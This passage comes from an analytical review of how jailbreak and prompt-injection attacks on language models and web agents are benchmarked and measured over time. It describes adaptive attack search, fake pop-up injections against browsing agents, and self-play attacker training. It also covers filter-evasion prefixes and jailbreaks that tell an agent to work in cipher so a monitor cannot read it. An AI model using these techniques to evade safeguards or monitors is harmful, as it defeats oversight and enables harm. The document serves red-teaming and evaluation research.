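Nasr and colleagues' results contain a real example, because Meta-SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with extra training against injections. The stored attack's success rate fell from 35% on the original model to 5% on the trained one, but the search attack's fell only from 100% to 96%. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from the stored attack no longer working.

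The training did make the model harder to attack, since the median search needed 37 queries instead of 14. Such differences are hard to see when the success rate is close to 100%. The tester can reveal them by lowering the query budget until the fresh attack breaks the old model about half the time.

### Turning new papers into new tests

One way to keep a benchmark current is to add attacks as researchers publish them. This has been slow because each paper comes with its own code, or none, and someone has to adapt or write it. Fang and colleagues used AI agents to do this. One agent reads the paper and writes a detailed plan, a second turns the plan into a program, and a third compares the program with the plan line by line. The process takes 28 minutes on average.

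Researchers rebuilt 30 jailbreak attacks and ran each under conditions close to those in its original paper. The rebuilt attacks' success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. This average understates how much the results differed, because differences in opposite directions cancel out. Individual attacks ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it, and the typical difference in either direction was 5.7 points.

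The correction procedure was also one-sided. If a rebuilt attack scored more than 10 points below its published result, another agent looked for mistakes and tried to fix them. No such check followed when an attack did much better than published. Such an attack is useful for finding weaknesses, but it isn't a faithful copy of the original. Judging by the reported gains from the repairs, the average would have been about two points lower without them.

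The researchers rebuilt five attacks both with the original code and from the paper alone. The average success rate was 86.3% with the code and 66.5% without it, compared with 77.0% reported in the papers. A benchmark built only from papers could therefore underestimate attacks whose papers leave out details.

Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten models with the same requests and the same judge. The strongest attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on up to eight of the ten. The results for three of the models show how much the choice of attack matters:

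| Target model | Average of 30 attacks | Weakest attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.8% | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.1% | 0% | 82% |

GPT-5.1 would have an attack success rate of 0% on a benchmark containing only DeepInception, TAP and AIM, but 87% on one containing only AIR and the two versions of JAIL-CON. All six are published jailbreaks. The age of the attacks explains only part of the difference, since AIM is from 2025 and AIR is from 2024. The result seems to depend on whether the model's training covered the type of disguise an attack uses.

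On GPT-OSS-120B, half of the attacks never worked, but Mousetrap succeeded 82% of the time, so the highest success rate is worth reporting as well as the average.

Published attacks still give only a minimum estimate of a model's vulnerability, because they aren't tailored to the target. *Claudini* proposes including attacks written by agents when estimating that minimum.

### Regenerating the test cases

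Researchers can also replace a benchmark's items while keeping its design. *ArenaBencher* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite existing test items, with instructions to keep the skill the same and the difficulty similar but change the wording. The model is also instructed to learn from examples how to write more effective questions, which could easily make the new items harder than the old ones. Checking this would require giving both versions to the same models.

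In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) build a jailbreak benchmark by running several published attacks against four small open models and collecting all the prompts. They keep the 500 prompts that broke the largest number of those models and use them to test other models. They can renew the benchmark by repeating the process with newer attacks and models added.

Prompts selected this way succeeded 81.8% of the time on models not used in the selection, compared with 53.1% for prompts chosen at random from the same collection. But when nearly every prompt works on nearly every model, the scores are close together and the models are harder to tell apart. The hardest set reliably distinguished between the models in 71% of pairs, while a less aggressive selection, with a success rate of 73.3%, did so in 84%.

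The researchers also built a second benchmark that shared no prompts with the first and ranked ten models on both. The rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.822, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. With ten models there are 45 pairs, and this figure means that four pairs changed places:

1 − 2 × 4/45 = 0.822.

So a renewed test can give nearly the same ranking. This was a fairly easy case, because the second benchmark was built from the same attacks and the same four models, and a renewal a year later would change both. The attack success rate against every model could also rise by 20 points while the ranking stayed the same.

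Because a benchmark of this kind gives every model the same prompts, the comparison is fair and easy to repeat, but it measures how well attacks transfer rather than how well a model resists an attacker targeting it specifically.

### Refining attacks for each defence

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) adapts its attacks to each defence. It tests agents that browse the web for a user. The attack pages contain an ordinary-looking pop-up, such as a request to sign in again, whose button leads to a page the attacker controls. The attack succeeds if the agent then does what the attacker wants, for example by typing into a fake sign-in form.

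The researchers first test each defence on a fixed set of pages. A small language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, then reads a description of the defence and revises each page in up to ten rounds, based on how the defence responds. The researchers test the selected page in three new runs, so a lucky success during the search doesn't count by itself.

They tested agents that read a page's buttons and links as well as a screenshot, and agents that see only the screenshot:

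| Defence | Type of agent | Fixed pages | Adapted pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | Reads buttons and links | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| SnapGuard | Screenshot only | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | Screenshot only | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-Context Defense | Screenshot only | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| WARD-2B | Reads buttons and links | 87.0% | 92.0% |

SnapGuard did well on the fixed pages partly by accident. It flags images that look too simple, and plain borders in the screenshots triggered it. The attacker model could change the background, so this protection didn't last.

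WARD-2B is more typical. For most of the defences, adapting the pages added little, because the fixed pages already succeeded at least 87% of the time. On an earlier benchmark whose pop-ups stated the malicious task openly, several of the same defences had cut the success rate to nearly zero. Most of the increase in success rate therefore came from a new kind of attack, and less from tailoring the attack to the defence. A maintainer who doesn't have the resources to adapt attacks to every defence can still learn a lot by adding new fixed ones.

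Adapted pages that had succeeded against an agent running on Qwen3-VL-8B also worked on agents running on two other models. Average success across defences was between 84% and 95%, compared with 97% to 98% on the original agent. All of these models are fairly small, so the results don't show how an agent built on a leading commercial model would respond.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues then trained WARD-2B on their attack pages, and the attack success rate fell to 0%. But the retrained detector raised false alarms on 77% of harmless pop-ups for one type of agent and 39% for the other, up from about 1%. They compare its 0% with the old detector's result on the fixed pages, and they don't report adapting the attacks again to the retrained detector, so the 0% is still a static result by the benchmark's own standard.

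### Comparing scores from different years

Renewing a benchmark keeps it difficult, but the new scores cannot be compared directly with earlier ones. Suppose attacks on model A succeed 20% of the time on the 2026 edition and 50% on the 2027 edition, while attacks on model B succeed 30% of the time on the 2027 edition. Model B is much harder to attack, but comparing its 2027 score with model A's 2026 score would suggest the opposite.

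Adaptive tests are hard to compare, even within one year. Nasr and colleagues warn that their success rates may not be comparable between defences, because they followed each defence's original test. Adaptive tests also use different texts against each target, and an unlucky search can make a model look safer than it is. Repeating the search several times for each target would show the size of this effect.

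Maintainers can deal with most of these problems, at some cost:

- **Keep a frozen set beside the renewed one.** The frozen set shows whether a new model has lost protection that older models had, though a good score on it gradually comes to mean less. The renewed set shows what current attacks can do. Keeping both private slows their ageing.
- **Run old models on each new edition.** In the example above, testing model A again would have settled the question. Open-weight models are best for this, since a company can change or withdraw a hosted model. The group should include both weak and robust models, because old models that fail every test can't show how much harder the new edition is.
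- **Store the responses and judge them again.** If the maintainers replace the judge, they can run the new one on last year's responses. Any difference must come from the judge, because the responses are the same. This costs far less than repeating the attacks.
- **Change one part at a time.** When a newer attacker model becomes available, the maintainers can run the old and new attackers on the same targets for one edition. The difference measures the improvement in the attacker.

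Few benchmarks do all of this yet. Fang and colleagues list as future work versioned releases with tests that keep old and new results comparable. Maple and colleagues plan to measure their judge's error in every release. That error was still too high in the first release, so they are withholding each model's results for individual types of harm until they can give margins of error.

Researchers should also report the attacker, the budget and the date with each score. For Meta-SecAlign, that would be a 96% success rate for a search attack using Gemini 2.5 Pro, with up to 800 queries per scenario, in October 2025. Someone testing its successor could repeat the attack with the same model and budget to measure how much the target had improved, then run it again with a newer attacker to see whether the target could resist a current attack. The first test would be impossible if Google had withdrawn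 Gemini 2.5 Pro by then, which is a reason to include an open-weight attacker from the start.

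## Attack results on released frontier models

Stored attacks and outdated attacker models can make a new commercial model look safer than it is, so the most useful tests of released models use up-to-date attacks and attacker models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) describes one such test from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, which is not affiliated with Anthropic. The test used two kinds of attack on three Anthropic models, with the same 7,826 harmful requests. The attacks succeeded in 5.76% of attempts on Opus 4.8, 2.72% on Fable 5 and 8.19% on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three.

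### Three Anthropic models under the same attacks

The first attack, TAP, is related to PAIR. It develops several versions of a request at once and keeps those that a scorer rates highest. Under Franco's settings, the usual form of TAP can send at most 24 prompts per request, while Nasr and colleagues' search could make up to 800 queries. In the second attack, PAP, the attacker model rewrites the request once, using a persuasion technique such as an appeal to authority, and gets no feedback.

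| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (7,826 attempts per model) | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One-shot persuasion (7,826 attempts per model) | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |

A response counted as a successful attack if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated it harmful. When Franco required only one or two votes, attacks succeeded slightly more often against Opus 4.8 than against Fable 5.1. When all five judges had to agree, the success rates fell to 1.4% for Opus 4.8, 0.8% for Fable 5 and 4.1% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5 was the most robust under every rule, but nobody checked the judges' verdicts by hand on a large sample.

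Franco also tried six fixed ways of disguising requests, such as encoding them, on the two older models. In 46,956 attempts on each model, these disguises succeeded 0.17% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% of the time on Fable 5.

Fable 5 gave an empty response in 44% of attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8 and 24% for Fable 5.1. Among the attempts that got a response, TAP succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage against TAP came largely from declining to answer. That may be right, but the requests Fable 5 answered were probably milder than those it didn't, so the adjusted rates cover different mixes of requests. An empty response also doesn't help an attacker, whatever caused it.

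The adjustment made little difference for persuasion. The rates were 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5%, so Fable 5.1 was much easier to persuade than its predecessor even when both replied.

### Whether Fable 5.1 or its attacker changed

Franco first tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with Qwen3-32B as the attacker, then tested Fable 5.1 some months later with the newer Qwen3.8-27B. Both attackers were open models with their refusals removed. Testing whether attacks keep pace requires updating the attacker as well as the target, as Franco did here. The newer attacker succeeded more often against Fable 5.1 than the older one did against Fable 5, but because the attacker and target both changed, we can't tell whether Fable 5.1 is weaker or the attacker is stronger.

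Panfilov and colleagues' median curve gives a rough estimate of how much the attacker would have had to improve to produce the overall rise from 2.72% to 8.19% if the target had stayed the same. The attacker's benchmark score would have had to rise by about 0.67 in log-odds, for example from 0.70 to 0.82. That is a large gain between model generations, but not an impossible one. The estimates for the two attacks differ widely, at about 0.34 for TAP and 1.7 for persuasion.

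Franco argues from this unevenness that the change can't be due entirely to the attacker, since a stronger attacker should help about equally with every kind of attack. I don't find that convincing, because the persuasion attack depends entirely on one piece of writing, while TAP gives a weak writer many more chances. A better writer could easily matter more for persuasion.

There is better evidence that Fable 5.1 itself changed. The older attacker persuaded Opus 4.8 in 3.0% of attempts, so its 0.4% success rate on Fable 5 probably reflects unusual resistance that Fable 5.1 partly lost. TAP's success rate on child-safety requests also fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1, and a stronger attacker should not have lowered the rate. Even this comparison is imperfect, because Franco changed TAP's scorer between the two rounds and the judges saw only the responses that the scorer had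 flagged.

Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would resolve most of the uncertainty, but Franco hasn't done it. The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 is the easier result to interpret, because both models faced the same attacker.

OpenAI has reported a similar setback in one of its own minor releases. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) quotes the models' system card, the safety report a developer publishes with a release. According to the card, OpenAI changed how readily both models refuse high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". So a developer's newer model can be easier to jailbreak than its predecessor, at least until the developer intervenes.

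### Expert hours and search costs

UK AISI measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across many harmful requests. The experts adapt to each model and learn from the last one, so the test stays somewhat up to date. In December 2025, UK AISI reported that the time had risen 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The figure comes from one pair of models and covers only requests about biological misuse.

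Davies said it took five hours to jailbreak a model for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. His team took between about 30 minutes and five hours to jailbreak the latest models, depending on the provider. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

More recently, the institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder. For GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, it found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, as the security company Penligent reports from OpenAI's system card.

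These figures show no sign of another 40-fold increase, but they can't be added to the earlier comparison because cyber and biological safeguards differ. The experts' tools and experience also improve, so if a team still needs six hours, the target has probably become harder to break.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimated the cost in dollars instead. In July 2026, the team at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, created 1,500 combinations of 67 jailbreak techniques, 1,000 at random and 500 with expert guidance. Most of the techniques were adapted from public sources. The team counted a combination as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

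| Target | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations of techniques, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. With more than 100 million possible combinations, as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks could remain. They also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses. Ma and colleagues' agent, which does adapt, succeeded on all 50 of its test requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, though it needed only one success per request, not a technique that works across many requests.

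The two strongest models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had no universal jailbreaks, but neither did their predecessors, so this test can't show whether Anthropic or OpenAI made progress between releases. It can show this for xAI's Grok. Expert-guided attacks produced 10 universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more.

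### Attacks from public competitions

In Gray Swan's public competitions, people attack AI agents with prompt injections. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes results for 1,810 attacks selected from rounds held in early 2026. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 27.0% on GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% on GPT-6 Astra.

That is a large improvement, but the attacks are older than both models, so their writers couldn't adapt them to either. OpenAI also says that the version of Astra tested had safeguards enabled but doesn't say whether Sol had them, so some of the difference may come from the safeguards rather than the model.

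OpenAI also rebuilt the arena from a 2025 prompt-injection competition and compared human red-teamers with GPT-Red, its trained attacker model. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%. This fits the forecast that human red-teamers will fall behind, although OpenAI doesn't report how long the humans worked or how many attempts they had.

### How OpenAI renews its attackers

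OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which attacker and defenders learn at the same time:

1. GPT-Red controls one part of a scenario, such as an email or a web page banner, and writes an injection.
2. Several different defender models try to complete their tasks.
3. Training rewards GPT-Red when an injection succeeds, and rewards the defenders when they resist it and finish the task.
4. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks to keep earning rewards.

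OpenAI has used GPT-Red or its progressively stronger predecessors to train each production model since GPT-5.3. The attackers therefore improved over several releases, but OpenAI doesn't say that it trained a new attacker for each release.

OpenAI also compared GPT-Red with an ordinary GPT-5.5 that had only been told to attack. Both attacked a coding agent running on GPT-5.4 mini, in 10 scenarios that GPT-Red hadn't trained on. GPT-Red got the agent to leak data in more scenarios than GPT-5.5 did, and used fewer tokens. This again suggests that a developer that can afford the training is better off with a specialised attacker than a general-purpose one.

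In another test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation before attacking the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 to sell also for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. An attacker can thus refine an attack in simulation and make few failed attempts on the live system that anyone could notice.

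OpenAI continued this approach with GPT-6 Astra. Astra failed on 0.21% of GPT-Red's indirect injections, which reach the model through material it reads, compared with 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI had trained Astra to resist such attacks, so the jailbreak tests with unfamiliar attackers are better evidence of general robustness.

In one of these tests, held-out attackers (ones not used in Astra's training) could probe the model over several turns and change their approach, and Astra still did better than earlier models. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks is less informative, even though half of it came from a held-out attacker. Attacker models wrote those prompts to break earlier GPT models, so the earlier GPT models would probably have scored worse than Astra even if Astra were no more robust in general.

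OpenAI also searched for new jailbreaks that could get past both Astra and its filters. In one part of the search, just running the target took the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor. The red-teamers could often read Astra's private reasoning and the filters' internal rules, which outsiders can't. They found jailbreaks that got Astra to help write software exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that both unlocked forbidden behaviour and left the model able to do the work well.

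### What a jailbreak costs in answer quality

The second condition matters because a jailbreak can make the target's answers worse. For example, a model that has to decode a cipher before it can read the question may make mistakes it would otherwise avoid. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, an Anthropic paper from May, measured this loss as

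loss = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak ÷ accuracy without it).

Researchers applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless biology and science questions, because asking for real weapons instructions would be dangerous and the answers would be hard to grade. Averaged over five sets of questions, the jailbreaks lowered accuracy by 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, a small model, and by 7.7% for Opus 4.6 when it could think for as long as possible. The table gives accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

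| Model | Without a jailbreak | Average with a jailbreak | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 39% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 18% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 17% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4% | 87.3% | 6% |

An attack with a constant success rate can therefore become more dangerous as models improve. Suppose an attack gets past the safeguards of Haiku 4.5 and the thinking version of Opus 4.6 in 10% of attempts on each model, and the jailbroken models then answer as accurately as in the table. In 100 attempts on each, the attacker gets about four correct answers from Haiku and nearly nine from Opus. The success rate on Opus would have to fall to about 4.5% for the two models to give the same number of correct answers. Opus would probably also answer harder questions correctly, which may matter more than the number of correct answers.

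Slightly more than half of this increase comes from the smaller loss, and the rest from Opus being more accurate to begin with. Newer models account for only part of the smaller loss. The loss was nearly the same for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 until Zhu and colleagues let Opus 4.6 think for longer.

The loss also depends on the task. In a preliminary test, nine jailbreaks reduced an Opus 4.6 agent's score on long biology tasks by an average of 40%. Some of the jailbreaks included instructions to keep working in cipher so that a monitor couldn't read the agent's work, but the agent managed to do so only part of the time. A jailbreak designed for agents might reduce performance much less. According to Penligent, the universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 worked on long cyber tasks and appeared to leave the model's performance intact.

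None of the 28 jailbreaks needed a language model to write it, so the results don't directly cover attacks such as PAIR and TAP. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which rewriting by a language model caused losses of more than 90%, presumably because the rewritten question often left out or changed what the attacker wanted to know. A better attacker model might preserve more of the question. If so, upgrading the attacker model would improve the answers as well as the success rate, but none of these studies tested this.

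### Models, filters, bans and patches

Commercial models have several layers of protection, and the tests above measured different ones.

| Test | What the attack had to get past |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's fixed and multi-turn jailbreak tests | The model alone |
| Franco's tests of Anthropic models | Whatever stood behind the public interface |
| UK AISI's search for GPT-5.5 jailbreaks | The safeguards planned for public use |
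| Zhu and colleagues' evasion test | Anthropic's filters |

OpenAI's filters include a fast classifier that flags risky topics and a slower model that determines whether to block the response. Another kind of filter monitors the model's internal activity and can pause a response while a second check runs. OpenAI trains the model and its filters separately so that they are less likely to fail on the same attack.

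An attack can still specialise in one layer of defence. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack from 2026, searches for a string to put in front of a request so that a filter overlooks it. When Zhu and colleagues ran it against Anthropic's filters, it evaded them with 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests, depending on the model. It reduced the accuracy of the thinking version of Opus 4.6 by only 2%. But a request also counted as evading the filters if they blocked nothing because the model refused, so the evasion rates don't show how often an attacker would get harmful help.

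When a filter screens a model's answers, a change in the overall attack success rate is hard to interpret. Suppose an attack gets a harmful answer from the model 10% of the time, and the filter stops 95% of those answers. The attack then succeeds 0.5% of the time. If that rate later falls to 0.1%, the model may now give a harmful answer only 2% of the time, or the filter may now stop 99% of them. An outsider who sees only the final result can't tell which change occurred. But an attacker who found a way around the filter would succeed 2% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second.

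Account restrictions also complicate testing. When an account seems risky, OpenAI may make the model refuse more of its requests, restrict its access or ban it. These restrictions could tighten during a search that sends hundreds of attacks from one account, so later failures would be weak evidence of how the model treats a new user. An attacker with many accounts might avoid this problem. Testing from an exempt account also avoids it, but leaves out a protection that real attackers face.

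Developers also patch their safeguards after someone reports an attack. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's protections after UK AISI found the six-hour jailbreak, but the institute couldn't check how well the final version worked. If an outsider resends a reported jailbreak and it fails, they can't tell whether OpenAI has blocked the technique or only that wording, because the old version is no longer available for comparison.

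A model can also change while keeping its name. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026 and published an update for ChatGPT in August. In Astra's system card, OpenAI warns that its figures for older models may come from versions later than the original releases. The GPT-5.6 Sol that Astra outperformed in September may therefore differ from the one FAR.AI tested in July.

Outside testers can reduce the problem by attacking the old and new models on the same days and sending the same set of requests at the start and end of the test. If the results of those requests differ by more than chance would explain, the system probably changed during the test, though only the developer can say how.
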